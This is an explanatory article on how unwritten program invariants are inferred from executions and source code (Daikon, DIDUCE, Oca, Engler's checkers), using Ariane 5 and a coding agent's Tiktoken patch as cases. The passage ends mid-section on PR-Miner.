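# Inferring a software system's unwritten invariants before an AI agent changes its code

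## What is an unwritten invariant, and why does a code change depend on it?

An invariant is a condition that holds every time execution reaches a given point in a program. For example, a banking program might have the invariant that the account number has ten digits whenever a certain line runs. Working software depends on many such conditions, but programmers write down only a few of them. An unwritten invariant is one that no test, type, assertion or specification encodes, although a comment or an old entry in the project's history may reveal it. Someone who changes the code without knowing its unwritten invariants can break the program while every automatic check still passes.

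Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues observed in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (2001) that existing programs state almost none of their invariants, so programmers can easily introduce errors when they change the code. Coding agents now face the same difficulty. These are language models that read a repository (the folder that holds a project's files and their history), edit files and run commands over many steps, often in a project they have never worked on before.

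### The terms, on one short function

The Python function below adds up numbers. It is a version of a textbook program that Ernst and colleagues use as their first example.

```python
def total(b, n):
    i = 0
    s = 0
    while i != n:
        s = s + b[i]
        i = i + 1
    return s
```

A function is a named piece of code that other code can call. This one receives a list of numbers `b` and a count `n`. `s` holds the running sum, and `i` counts the numbers added so far. The two lines under `while` repeat until `i` equals `n`, and then the function returns `s`. Given the list 4, 7, 2 and the count 3, `s` goes from 0 to 4, then 11, then 13.

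A precondition is what must be true when other code calls the function. The textbook's precondition is that `n` is at least 0. If `n` were −1, the loop would never reach its stopping point and would run off the end of the list. A postcondition is what the function guarantees when it returns, here that `s` is the sum of the first `n` numbers in `b`. Both are invariants, one at the function's entry and one at its exit. A third invariant is that each time execution reaches the `while` line, `s` equals the sum of the first `i` numbers and `i` lies between 0 and `n`. The function works because `i` equals `n` when the loop stops, which makes this invariant the same as the postcondition.

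A specification states what code should do, which may differ from what it does. A precondition and a postcondition together can serve as one. Trinity College Dublin's teaching page *Design by Contract* gives the example of a square-root function. The precondition is that the input is at least 0, and the postcondition is that the result multiplied by itself equals the input. This postcondition is slightly wrong on a real computer, which rounds the result, so the square of the computed root of 2 is not exactly 2.

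A test runs the code on some input and checks the outcome, for instance that `total([4, 7, 2], 3)` gives 13. The oracle is whatever determines whether an observed behaviour is correct. In this test, the oracle is the number 13, which a person worked out beforehand.

The textbook's precondition does not require `n` to equal the length of the list. Ernst and colleagues noticed this omission because their tool Daikon, which infers conditions from recorded executions, reported that the two were equal in all 100 runs they gave it. A likely invariant is a condition that held in every observed execution but may not hold in every possible one.

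Suppose a programmer tidies the function by replacing the loop with `return sum(b)`, Python's built-in way to add up a whole list. The test still passes, but whether the change is safe depends on the callers, so reading the function's seven lines isn't enough to tell. If every caller passes the full length, the result stays the same. But Ernst and colleagues point out that the original code could also be used to sum part of an array. A caller that passes 2 to get the sum of the first two numbers would now receive 13 instead of 11, with no error message.

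### A repair that the new code left out

In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a real change that went wrong in much this way. They gave coding agents 121 feature requests for six open-source Python projects. One was Tiktoken, OpenAI's library for splitting text into tokens, the numbered pieces in which a language model receives text. Programmers call Tiktoken from Python, but the part that does the encoding is written in Rust.

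The trouble concerned surrogates. Unicode gives each character a number, called a code point, and reserves a range of code points for surrogates. *chatgpt tokens and unicode* (Cook, 2025) describes these as code points that work in pairs to represent other code points and make no sense in isolation. Python text can still contain them. For example, a thumbs-up emoji can arrive as two surrogates instead of one character. The Rust encoder does not accept such text, so if it raises an error, Tiktoken's `encode` function converts the text to UTF-16 and back. The conversion joins each pair into the character it stands for and replaces each unpaired surrogate with the replacement character �. Then `encode` calls the Rust encoder again.

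The task asked for an option to encode a long text in overlapping windows of characters. Its description told the agent, which ran the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, to keep the existing repair for calls that did not use the option. The agent did, but the code it added for the option called the Rust encoder directly, without the repair. The patch (the set of changed lines that an agent hands in) passed all 18 functional checks for the task but failed a separate check for surrogates. Some texts that the library accepts in an ordinary call would cause an error if the user asked for windows.

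The task description mentioned the repair, but the agent missed that the new branch needed it too. Copying the repair into that branch would not quite have been enough. A window can end between the two halves of a pair, and repairing each window separately would then turn one emoji into two replacement characters, so the code has to repair the text before cutting it into windows. This is a single case that He and colleagues chose as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes.

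Tiktoken's public tests would not have caught the omission. In version 0.9.0, the test file checks the repair by passing a surrogate pair and a lone surrogate only to `encode`. Several other tests use Hypothesis, a library for property-based tests, which state a general condition and search generated inputs for a counterexample. Hypothesis' default text generator never produces surrogates because, as its *Strategies Reference* explains, they are invalid in UTF-8. The condition is therefore written down only for the path through `encode`, not for any path added later.

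It is debatable whether the condition is an invariant of Tiktoken, because version 0.12.0 does not repair surrogates on every path. openSUSE's *File tiktoken-0.12.0.obscpio of Package python-tiktoken* contains that version's source, in which four public functions pass a whole text to the Rust encoder. `encode` and `encode_ordinary` have the repair, but `encode_to_numpy` and `encode_with_unstable` do not. The condition is still an implicit contract, an obligation between parts of a system, or towards its users, that people rely on although nobody has stated it as a rule. Users can see its effects. Cook found that the library encodes every surrogate as token 5809, which is also the token for the replacement character. He and colleagues think new encoding paths must preserve this behaviour. That seems the better reading for this task, since a user who merely switches on windows would not expect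 text that worked before to fail, but the code alone does not prove it.

In the same study, an agent extended Jinja, a library that fills in text templates, and passed 171 functional checks, but it did not add an entry to the changelog, the project's list of changes for users, as Jinja's contribution guide requires. That requirement is a repository norm, a project-specific requirement or convention that governs how changes are made. It is not an invariant, because no execution of Jinja depends on it. The surrogate repair is both a norm for people who write new encoding paths and an invariant on the text that reaches the Rust encoder.

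### Ariane 5: the limit that held for the previous rocket

An invariant can also break when nobody touches the code that relies on it. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

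Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It calculated a value named BH, for horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. It then converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can go no higher than 32,767. A larger value makes the conversion fail with an error. The engineers had analysed the conversions, identified seven variables at risk of this error and protected four of them. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected, partly because the unit's computer had a workload target of at most 80%, and partly because they had reasoned that the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

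For Ariane 4 the reasoning about BH was sound. The alignment software ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of an old requirement that the crew be able to restart a late countdown quickly, and on Ariane 4's trajectory BH could not reach the limit in that time. In the terms above, "BH fits into 16 bits at this line" was a likely invariant, true of every flight so far. Ariane 5 had no use for alignment after lift-off, but the software still ran, and the rocket built up horizontal velocity five times faster. At 36.7 seconds BH passed the limit and the back-up unit stopped. The active unit, running identical software, stopped about 0.05 seconds later and sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The nozzles swung to their extreme position, and the rocket turned too sharply and broke up. The failed conversion need not have destroyed the rocket, but the specification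 required the processor to shut down after any exception, and the Board blames that rule as well.

The engineers had a justification for leaving BH unprotected, but the Board found no reference to it in the source code. The project partners had agreed on the assumption at several contractual levels, but the volume of documentation hid it from outside reviewers. They had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so nobody tested the unit against it. The Board asked the project to identify all implicit assumptions the code makes about values from the equipment, check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use, and give justification documents the same attention as code.

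Jézéquel and Meyer (1997) argued in *Put it in the contract* that the limit on BH was stated in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They thought that including it in the module as a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`, would probably have saved the rocket. Garlington (1997) disagreed on several counts in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. The Board's wording leaves open whether any document stated the limit clearly. The proposed precondition applies to a number that is already an integer, whereas the flight failed during the conversion to an integer, so the error would have occurred before the check. The precondition also sets no lower bound. Most importantly, even with a perfect precondition, a reviewer would still have lacked the Ariane 5 trajectory to compare it with.

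On Ariane, Garlington has the stronger case. A written limit helps only if someone compares it with the new conditions, and the project had removed the data needed for that comparison. This is a weak argument against writing limits down in general, since without a written limit there is nothing to compare. Even with hindsight and the accident report, two advocates of written preconditions still got the proposed line wrong.

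### Three grades of "unwritten"

Unwritten conditions differ in where a trace of them survives, and that decides how anyone could recover them.

Grade one covers conditions that have a trace in the repository, which may be a comment, nearby code that takes the same precaution, or a message in the project's history. The surrogate repair is in this grade because `encode` performs it, a comment beside the code explains why, and tiktoken's *Changelog* lists it under version 0.3.3. A careful reader can find a grade-one condition but still has to decide which code it applies to.

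In grade two, an invariant leaves traces only in run-time behaviour. The code of `total` doesn't refer to the length of the list, so if the function is in a library and its callers are in other people's programs, the fact that `n` equals that length shows only in the values passed when those programs run. Ernst and colleagues note that recorded executions can reveal properties of a program's context that analysis of its text cannot. But a record covers only what has already happened, so measurements from any number of Ariane 4 flights would have confirmed that BH stayed under its limit.

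Grade three is knowledge that only people or outside systems hold. Tiktoken's README has instructions for OpenAI employees to check the internal documentation or contact a named maintainer, and its test file opens with a remark that more tests exist but are not public. Those tests may or may not try surrogates on every path, and an outsider cannot find out by reading the repository or running the code. Recovering such a condition requires asking somebody or obtaining the missing data.

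A condition can leave traces of several grades, and it then counts as the lowest grade that is enough to recover it. Parts of a condition can also differ in grade, as they did in Ariane 5. The unit's Ada source code protected four conversions and left three unprotected, a grade-one sign that somebody had made a choice. The reason was in project documents. Whether that reason still held depended on the new rocket's trajectory, which was grade three for anyone who had only the software and its specification.

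### Where an agent could learn of an invariant

In a coding agent, a controlling program sends the task description to a language model, then runs each command the model replies with and returns the output until the model submits a patch. He and colleagues allowed up to 300 model calls per task. The agent can first learn of an invariant from the task description, which in the Tiktoken case covered the old path but not the new one. It then searches the repository and opens files, where it can find grade-one traces if it reads the code around the planned edit, the project's instruction files and the relevant history. Before editing, it can also find grade-two traces by running the existing code on unusual inputs and observing the values. After editing, it normally runs the project's tests, but these reveal a broken condition only if somebody wrote a test for it, so a pass is weak evidence that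 unwritten invariants still hold. The agent can reach grade three only by asking a person or querying the outside system. It may skip any of these steps, or edit first and investigate afterwards. For the Tiktoken task, it would have been enough to encode one text containing a surrogate, first without windows and then with them, and compare the results.

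## How are invariants inferred from a program's executions?

A dynamic invariant detector does systematically what an agent does by hand when it runs the existing code on unusual inputs and watches the values. It records the values of a program's variables while the program runs, then lists the conditions that held for every recorded value. The best-known detector is Daikon, which detected the missing condition on `total`. It needs only the program and something that runs it, usually the project's tests, so it works even on code whose authors wrote nothing down. But the conditions it lists are only likely invariants, and someone still has to find out which ones hold in general.

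### From recorded values to conditions

Daikon first instruments the program by inserting extra code at chosen program points. Ernst and colleagues chose the entry and exit of each function and, optionally, the top of each loop. Each time execution reaches one of these points, the extra code writes one sample, the values of the variables in scope, to a trace file. The call `total([4, 7, 2], 3)` gives one sample at the entry, four at the `while` line and one at the exit.

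Daikon then tries conditions from a fixed list of templates, which have blanks for variables and constants. For a single number x, the templates in the 2001 version include x = a, a ≤ x ≤ b, x ≠ 0 and "x leaves the remainder a when divided by b". Templates for two numbers include x ≤ y and y = ax + b, and those for three include z = ax + by + c. Templates for lists include "the list is sorted" and "the list contains x". At each program point, Daikon fills in every template with every variable, pair or triple that fits.

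Many useful conditions involve quantities that the program has no variable for. For example, the code of `total` never computes the length of `b`. Daikon therefore adds derived variables, such as a list's length, its sum, its first and last elements, and the part of it before position i. It can also derive variables from other derived variables, such as the sum of the first i elements, which appears in the loop invariant of `total`.

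Daikon checks the samples in turn and drops a condition at the first sample that violates it. The table shows this for two conditions and the four samples at the `while` line.

| Sample | i | s | s = 4i | s = sum of the first i elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | holds | holds |
| 3 | 2 | 11 | fails, 4i is 8 | holds |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | not checked again | holds |

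The condition s = 4i comes from the template y = ax + b. Two samples determine the constants a and b, but the third does not satisfy the resulting equation. The true invariant remains, but so do false conditions such as n = 3, at least until another call passes a different count.

In one C program that Ernst and colleagues examined, an average program point had 6 original variables and 65 derived ones. Those 71 variables form 2,485 pairs and 57,155 triples. Daikon can handle this many combinations because most of the conditions it tests fail within a few samples, so its running time depends mainly on the ones that remain.

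### Coincidences and clutter

A false condition can also survive because the program ran too few times to violate it. Daikon estimates how likely that is. Suppose x has always been between −10 and 9, a range of r = 20 values, but has never been 0. If every value in the range were equally likely, s samples would all miss 0 with probability (1 − 1/r)^s, which is about 0.077 for 50 samples and 0.006 for 100. Ernst and colleagues have Daikon report a condition only when this probability is below 0.01, so it would first report x ≠ 0 after 90 samples. They recommend a much smaller limit for real use, because a tool that tries millions of conditions would otherwise report thousands of coincidences.

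The figure 0.006 assumes that all values are equally likely, and it is not the probability that x can be 0. The assumption is often wrong for the values that cause trouble. If x is 0 in only one call out of 1,000, for example when a connection drops, then 100 samples contain no 0 about 90% of the time. Daikon would then usually report x ≠ 0, and a programmer who believed it might delete the code that handles the dropped connection.

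The calculation also assumes that each sample is new evidence. Ernst and colleagues ran the textbook version of `total` on 100 random arrays, which gave 1,107 samples at the top of the loop because the loop repeats. The array does not change during a run, so these samples contained only 100 different arrays. An element could have any of 201 values. The chance that it is never 0 in 100 samples is 0.61, but in 1,107 samples it is 0.004, low enough to pass the test. Daikon reported conditions at the loop that it had not reported at the entry or exit. Ernst and colleagues eliminated them by having Daikon count a value again only if the program had set the variable since the last visit.

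Other filters remove conditions that are true but useless. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of two variables, one holding the current temperature and the other the number of seconds since 1970. The temperature is always the smaller number, but Daikon can use an analysis of which variables belong together to skip the comparison. It also leaves out conditions that follow from others. If two variables are always equal, it checks only one of them. By 2007 the list had grown to 75 kinds of condition and 25 kinds of derived variable, and removing redundant conditions had cut the number to check by 99%.

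### Conditions that describe the tests

The 100 random arrays each had 7 to 13 elements between −100 and 100. Daikon recovered the textbook's loop invariant from these runs, along with its postcondition, which it printed as `S = sum(B)`. It also printed `N = size(B)`, which must hold for `return sum(b)` to be safe. Daikon also found every formally stated precondition, postcondition and loop invariant for the other programs in two chapters of the book.

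Daikon also reported that `N` lies between 7 and 13, which is a property of the test arrays rather than the program. When Ernst and colleagues drew the lengths and values from exponential distributions instead, the bound disappeared and the output almost exactly matched the textbook's. The original output listed both the bound and `N = size(B)` as preconditions that held in all 100 runs. Most programmers would recognise the bound as an accident, but they would have to check the callers to know whether `N = size(B)` always holds.

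StackAr, a Java class from a data-structures textbook, implements a stack, which is a collection in which a program adds and removes items at one end. It stores the items in an array of fixed size. The variable `topOfStack` is the position of the last item, or −1 if there are none. Daikon found that `topOfStack` always stays between −1 and the last position in the array. It also found that every position above `topOfStack` contains `null`, Java's marker for "no object", and that no other position does.

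Daikon reported the condition that items are never `null` because the tests never put `null` on the stack. Ernst and colleagues point out in the 2007 paper that StackAr itself doesn't require this. But its method for removing an item returns `null` if the stack is empty, so a caller that takes `null` to mean "empty" relies on nobody adding `null` to the stack. In a program with such a caller, the condition would be an implicit contract, even though Daikon found it only because the tests were incomplete.

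The condition on unused positions is a real rule of the class. The methods that remove an item also clear its position so Java can reclaim the memory. In the textbook's version, the method that empties the stack did not clear the positions. Nimmer and Ernst (2002) report in *Automatic Generation of Program Specifications* that they noticed the error because Daikon's output lacked the condition they expected.

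### Changing a C program with the output at hand

The most direct test of whether such lists help people change code is an experiment by Ernst and colleagues on `replace`, a 563-line C program that finds and replaces text. Its search patterns could include `*`, for "zero or more of the preceding item", and the task was to add `+`, for "one or more". The program had no comments or documentation. Ernst and colleagues ran it on 100 of its 5,542 test cases and gave Daikon's output to two programmers, who made the change together without further help.

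The programmers planned to copy `stclose`, the function that handles `*`, and adapt the copy. They believed that the loop inside `stclose` ran on every call, which required `lastj` to be less than `*j`. Daikon reported only that `lastj` was less than or equal to `*j`. The programmers then searched the trace for calls in which the two were equal, and found some in which `*j` was 101 or more, although the array it indexed had only 100 elements. Long patterns were overrunning the array, and the 5,542 tests had apparently never revealed the error to anyone.

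Elsewhere, the programmers expected one position always to be smaller than another, but the inferred invariants did not include this condition. In some traced runs the first position was 100 and the second was 1, so the programmers dropped the assumption before writing code that relied on it. Another inferred condition, that two functions always ran equally often, held only because the 100 chosen test cases never reached one of the program's branches.

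After the change, Ernst and colleagues added tests for `+`, ran Daikon again and compared the new list of conditions with the old one. Most conditions were the same, which suggested that the rest of the program still behaved as before. One expected difference was that the new function lengthened the stored pattern by at least two characters, whereas the old one added exactly one. Such a comparison can reveal that an edit has changed behaviour elsewhere, if the tests exercise the affected code.

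The study covered two programmers working on one small program, with no control group. Ernst and colleagues say the programmers could have learned everything they did through careful reading, text searches and a debugger. They claim the list helped by drawing attention to facts that nobody would have thought to check, such as the array overrun.

### How accurate is the list?

Ernst and colleagues wrote in 2007 that Daikon's precision was over 95% and its recall over 90%. These figures come from experiments in which Nimmer and Ernst added Daikon's conditions to eleven Java programs as annotations and ran ESC/Java on them. ESC/Java is a static checker that tries to prove, without running the code, that certain run-time errors cannot occur. It proved 530 of the reported conditions and failed to prove 24, for a precision of 0.96. It needed another 55 conditions that Daikon had not reported, for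 a recall of 0.91.

These results are good, but recall here covers only what the checker needed to rule out run-time errors, not everything the programs had to do. The largest program had 1,031 lines, excluding blanks and comments. Nimmer and Ernst had also extended most of the test suites, some of which had originally made only three or four calls to each method, and used Daikon's own output to see what was missing. ESC/Java also checks each method assuming that the annotations on the others are correct. For StackAr it proved all 25 conditions, including that items are never `null`, which it can prove only by assuming that callers never add `null`. These figures can therefore count a condition as correct even though it comes from the tests rather than the code.

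Unit tests, which check one module in isolation, gave poor conditions because they make few calls and concentrate on boundary values. Those values are rare in normal use, so they distort the test for whether a condition held only by chance. System tests, which run a whole program, tended to give good conditions immediately. To learn how callers use a function, an agent would therefore do better to record runs of the whole program than to run the function's own unit tests.

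In a controlled study, *Invariant Inference for Static Checking* (2002), Nimmer and Ernst prepared three test suites for each of three textbook classes. The smallest consisted of the textbook's example calls. The middle one took three to five minutes to prepare, and the best took about half an hour. Each cell gives Daikon's precision, then its recall.

| Class | Example calls | Minutes of work | Half an hour |
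|---|---|---|---|
| DisjSets (sets that can merge) | 0.65, 0.57 | 0.71, 0.74 | 0.94, 0.97 |
| StackAr (stack) | 0.54, 0.52 | 0.83, 0.73 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| QueueAr (queue) | 0.37, 0.44 | 0.47, 0.56 | 0.74, 0.75 |

In the study, 41 programmers then each annotated two of the classes, with up to an hour per class, to try to get ESC/Java to prove that no run-time error would occur. Some received Daikon's conditions. Others used Houdini, a tool that guesses annotations and discards those that ESC/Java cannot prove, and a control group worked alone. Nobody finished QueueAr. On the other two classes, 36% of the unaided programmers succeeded, compared with 71% of those who had either tool. Everyone who had Daikon's output from the best test suite succeeded, but the differences between the tools were not statistically significant.

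Most of the programmers who had Daikon's output found it easy to remove wrong conditions. The exception was in DisjSets, which links each element to a "parent". In the smaller test suites, every parent happened to have a lower number than its child. The textbook's diagrams showed the same pattern, so some people spent time trying to prove a false rule.

In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues found the same task much harder without a checker. They gave 30 students in South Korea printouts of a Java class with Daikon's conditions and asked them to mark each condition as correct or incorrect. Depending on the class and the group, the students on average misjudged 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct conditions and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones. The 58.6% was for StackAr, the shortest of the three classes. Neither the length of the program nor the students' grades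 or experience explained how well they did.

Staats and colleagues present this as contradicting the earlier study, but the programmers in that study had ESC/Java to tell them which conditions it could not prove, while the students had only pencil and paper. Both results could hold if people are poor at spotting a false condition by reading but good at removing one that a tool has flagged. In that case, a list of likely invariants is a weak basis for a decision unless the reader can also try to disprove each one.

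### Cost, templates and inputs

Recording and checking can take a lot of time and disk space. In the 2001 experiments, Daikon needed 220 seconds for an average program point in `replace` with 1,000 test cases. Ernst and colleagues say the time grows roughly quadratically with the number of variables, though on their trend line five times as many variables took only about eight times as long. The machine and the prototype were slow, but the size of the traces was also a problem. Nimmer and Ernst had to leave out three classes of a program for driving directions because the classes ran so often that the traces would not fit on disk. Researchers have applied Daikon to air-traffic-control software of over a million lines, but for large programs they often have to select part of the code or switch off some templates.

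If no template fits a condition, Daikon cannot find it, however many tests there are. For example, QueueAr stores a queue in an array whose contents can wrap around from the end to the beginning. The unused positions depend on several variables at once, which was too complicated for Daikon's templates. In the Tiktoken case, the Rust encoder needs text with no code points from 55,296 to 57,343, the surrogate range. Daikon's 2001 templates can express a lower and an upper limit, but not a gap between them.

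Daikon's results also depend on the inputs the program is run on. For `replace`, the reported conditions changed most between 500 and 1,000 random test cases and less after that. The suites of 2,000 and 2,500 cases differed on only 2.5% of the two-variable conditions. However, the output for 3,000 cases differed from the others in a way that Ernst and colleagues could not fully explain. More tests of the same kind do not necessarily help. When Ernst and colleagues fed `replace` random characters, few of them formed valid search patterns, so the functions that build the patterns hardly ran. A generator that followed the grammar of valid inputs produced conditions much closer to those from the hand-written tests.

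### DIDUCE, which reports exceptions

Daikon lists invariants after the runs are over. *Tracking Down Software Bugs Using Automatic Anomaly Detection* (Hangal and Lam, 2002) presents DIDUCE, a Java tool that checks conditions while the program runs. For each value it tracks, DIDUCE starts with the strictest possible condition, that the value never changes. When a new value breaks the condition, DIDUCE can report the violation, and it then loosens the condition just enough to admit the value. A user can therefore train it on runs that work and then see which conditions a failing run violates.

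To keep this fast, DIDUCE stores only the first value seen, V, and a mask, M, for each condition. M has a 1 for every binary digit that has never changed. If a new value W differs from V at any digit where M still has a 1, DIDUCE has found a violation, and it sets those digits of M to 0.

Hangal and Lam's best example comes from a simulator that engineers at Sun used to compare processor designs. A variable recorded whether a slot in the simulated memory cache was empty (00 in binary), occupied (01) or pending (10). For hours its value at a certain line was always 00 or 01, so only the last digit had changed. Then the value was 10, which changed the first digit, and DIDUCE reported it. The code there was searching for a free slot and accepted only 00, when it should also have accepted 10. The simulator had been giving wrong results without any sign of failure, and the engineers were already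 using them.

DIDUCE ranks violations by confidence, which is the number of times the program has evaluated an expression divided by the number of values its condition allows. The value 2 caused the largest drop in confidence of the run. DIDUCE found two unknown errors in the simulator and helped trace three others. It also reported about ten rare situations that were not errors, though the programmer found them informative. In one case it reported that simulated time had moved backwards, but nobody noticed because the message appeared so early, among many others.

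Hangal and Lam also suggest checking whether a change to one part of a program disturbs the rest. They did not test this systematically, but one of their debugging cases was similar. A programmer had extended Java's library for secure connections, and a failure appeared in seemingly unrelated code. After two days of searching, the programmer trained DIDUCE on runs that worked, and it quickly flagged an unusual result from a function that reads incoming data. Instrumented programs ran 6 to 20 times slower, which is tolerable for debugging but hard to accept for every edit.

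### Language models as a source of conditions

Agitator, a commercial testing product inspired by Daikon, showed programmers the conditions it had observed so that they could improve their tests. Researchers later used Daikon's output to train language models and to judge patches. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) replaces Daikon's templates with a language model as the source of candidate conditions. Its tool, Oca, gives the model the source code of a Java method and asks for conditions that should hold at the method's entry and exit. Oca discards those that do not compile, inserts the rest into the program and runs the project's tests. It keeps a condition if the tests evaluated it at least once and it was never false and never raised an error.

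A language model can propose conditions that call the project's own functions. For example, one method in Spring, a widely used Java framework, converts a collection to another type, and returns the collection unchanged if it already fits that type. Oca reported this rule, using Spring's function for checking whether one type fits another. Daikon reported only that the method does not modify a certain internal object. On average, 28% of the conditions that Oca kept call a project-specific function, which no Daikon template can do.

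This freedom means that a proposed condition can run code that changes the program's data, which Oca cannot rule out in advance. If a test fails after the conditions are added, Oca reruns the test with different subsets of them until it finds the condition responsible, then disables it. A side effect that doesn't make any test fail can still distort the results.

Arvan and colleagues compared Oca and Daikon on open-source Java projects. They inspected a sample of each tool's conditions by hand and judged 18% of Oca's and 76% of Daikon's to be false in general. When they turned the conditions into property-based tests, Oca's exposed 9 of 25 real bugs and Daikon's exposed 4. Oca took 566 minutes and used 27 gigabytes of disk space, while Daikon took 2,817 minutes and used 827 gigabytes.

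Differences in method can explain why Nimmer and Ernst measured a precision of 0.96 while Arvan and colleagues, including Ernst, found 76% of conditions false. Nimmer and Ernst used small programs with tests they had improved, and counted a condition as right if ESC/Java could prove it from the other annotations. Arvan and colleagues used real projects with their existing tests and asked whether each condition was true in general. The newer figure is the better guide for an agent in an unfamiliar repository.

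Oca still depends on the tests to refute the conditions its model proposes. Its share of false conditions is probably lower because the model proposes fewer and more plausible ones, so weak tests have fewer false ones to miss. However, a model that reads only the code of `total` might never propose that `n` equals the list's length, whereas Daikon's blind search tries this condition automatically.

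*SemLoc* (2026) tested conditions from language models and from Daikon, separately and combined, in fault localization, the search for the line that causes a failure. The experiment inserted the conditions into faulty programs as checks and ranked lines of code by which checks failed. Daikon supplied 78 conditions per program and the models 3.4. The faulty line came first in 32.2% of programs with the models' conditions and in 3.8% with Daikon's. Adding Daikon's conditions to the models' made the ranking worse, because many of the added conditions failed far from the fault. With gpt-oss-120b, the faulty line came first in 31.1% of programs instead of 38.4%. With GPT-5.5 the loss was smaller, two points from a starting value of 24.6%.

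The comparison somewhat favours the models, since they saw the failing tests and Daikon learned only from the passing ones. The comparison also combined the conditions in a scoring procedure and did not show Daikon's list to a model. An agent might benefit from reading a short, filtered list before an edit, but the result in *SemLoc* is a reason not to give the agent Daikon's raw output.

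## How are unwritten rules found by reading the code?

Daikon infers rules only from code that runs, and some code rarely does. Device drivers, which control particular pieces of hardware, make up most of an operating system, but a typical site has fewer than ten of the hundreds of devices they serve. The source code of all the drivers can still be read. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) treated source code as evidence of what its programmers believed. If two pieces of code imply contradictory beliefs, at least one belief is wrong, and a tool can report the conflict without determining which.

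### Beliefs that contradict each other

A pointer is a variable that holds the address of some data in memory. The value null means that it points to nothing, and a program that reads through a null pointer usually crashes. A Linux driver contained this code, shortened here:

```c
if (card == NULL) {
    printk("capidrv-%d ...", card->contrnr);
}
```

The second line runs only if `card` is null, but to print its error message it reads a value from the place `card` points to, which crashes the kernel, the core of the operating system. Anyone who writes `card->contrnr` must believe that `card` is not null, so Engler and colleagues call this a MUST belief. Another driver read through a pointer and tested three lines later whether the pointer was null, so either the test was pointless or the read was unsafe. Programmers had copied that mistake into twenty places.

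To find such conflicts, the checker follows each path through a function and records what the code implies about every pointer. Reading through a pointer implies that it is not null. Testing a pointer for null implies that it could have been null or non-null before the test, and that afterwards it is null on one branch and non-null on the other.

The same method found security holes. A kernel must not read directly through an address that a user's program supplies, so it copies the data with special routines. If one line passes a pointer to such a routine and another reads through it directly, the programmer has treated the pointer as both dangerous and safe. Engler and colleagues also compared functions that do the same job in different drivers. Of the functions that handle writing to a device, 55 treated their second argument as a user's address. Two read through it directly, and both were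 errors. A coding agent writing a new driver could infer the rule from those 55 functions, even if nothing in the new driver's file mentions it.

### Rules that most of the code follows

Often the code only hints at a belief. If a function calls `lock` and later `unlock`, the programmer may think that the two belong together, or the pairing may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues call this a MAY belief. They start from a template, such as "a call to A must be followed by a call to B", and let the tool fill in every plausible pair of functions. The tool assumes that each resulting rule is true, counts how many places obey it, and ranks the violations by

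z = (e/n − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule applies, e is the number of those places that obey it, and p0 is the baseline share for comparison, usually 0.9. The denominator is the standard error, which is how much a share measured at n places typically varies by chance. If 99 of 100 places obey the rule, the share is 0.09 above p0 and the standard error is 0.03, so z is 3.

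| Places that obey | Share | z |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 3.33 |
| 999 of 1,000 | 0.999 | 10.4 |

A rule with one exception in 100 places scores higher than a rule with none in ten, because ten places are little evidence.

Engler and colleagues first tried accepting every rule that scored above a fixed threshold. A low threshold produced too many false alarms, and a high one left nothing interesting. They instead ranked the violations, read from the top, and stopped when too many were false. The table shows what they found in Linux and OpenBSD, another operating system. The first four rows come from contradictions and the last three from the statistic.

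| Kind of error | System | Errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer known to be null, then used | Linux 2.4.7 | 79 | 26 |
| Pointer used, then tested for null | Linux 2.4.7 | 102 | 4 |
| Test whose result is already known | Linux 2.4.7 | 24 | 10 |
| Direct use of a user's address | Linux 2.4.1, OpenBSD 2.8 | 30 | 19 |
| Result used without a check for failure | Linux 2.4.1, OpenBSD 2.8 | 195 | 37 |
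| Memory used after the program freed it | Linux 2.4.1 | 23 | 11 |
| Second call of a pair missing | Linux 2.4.1 | 23 | 11 |

About one report in five was false. This figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because reports further down the ranked lists were less likely to be real.

One of the worst errors involved `seg_alloc`, a Linux function that returns a pointer. When it fails, it returns an error code encoded as a pointer instead of null. One caller used the special test for this. Another tested for null, so it treated the failure as success and wrote to the address formed by the error code. Engler and colleagues had never thought of this kind of error, and their checker found it only because the two callers tested the result differently. In effect, the callers' code revealed a postcondition of `seg_alloc`.

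But several callers can also follow a rule that is false. In a commercial system, four places checked whether a function named `GetFrame` had failed, although it never returned to its caller. An early version could fail, and programmers kept copying the old check after the interface changed. Copying also weakens the statistic, which counts each copy as separate evidence. One driver took the kernel's main lock and did not release it after an error, and four other drivers contained the same mistake.

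Engler and colleagues were looking for bugs, so they found rules that the code always obeys uninteresting, because there are no violations to report. For an agent about to change the code, those are some of the most valuable rules, since its own edit could be the first violation. Engler and colleagues did suggest that once a function is stable, a tool could check later versions against the beliefs that the old code implies.

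### Rules with many parts

Templates limit a tool to the kinds of rule that someone thought of in advance. *PR-Miner* (Li and Zhou, 2005) does without them by applying a method that shops use to find products that customers often buy together. It looks for function calls, variables and data types that often occur together within the functions of a C program.

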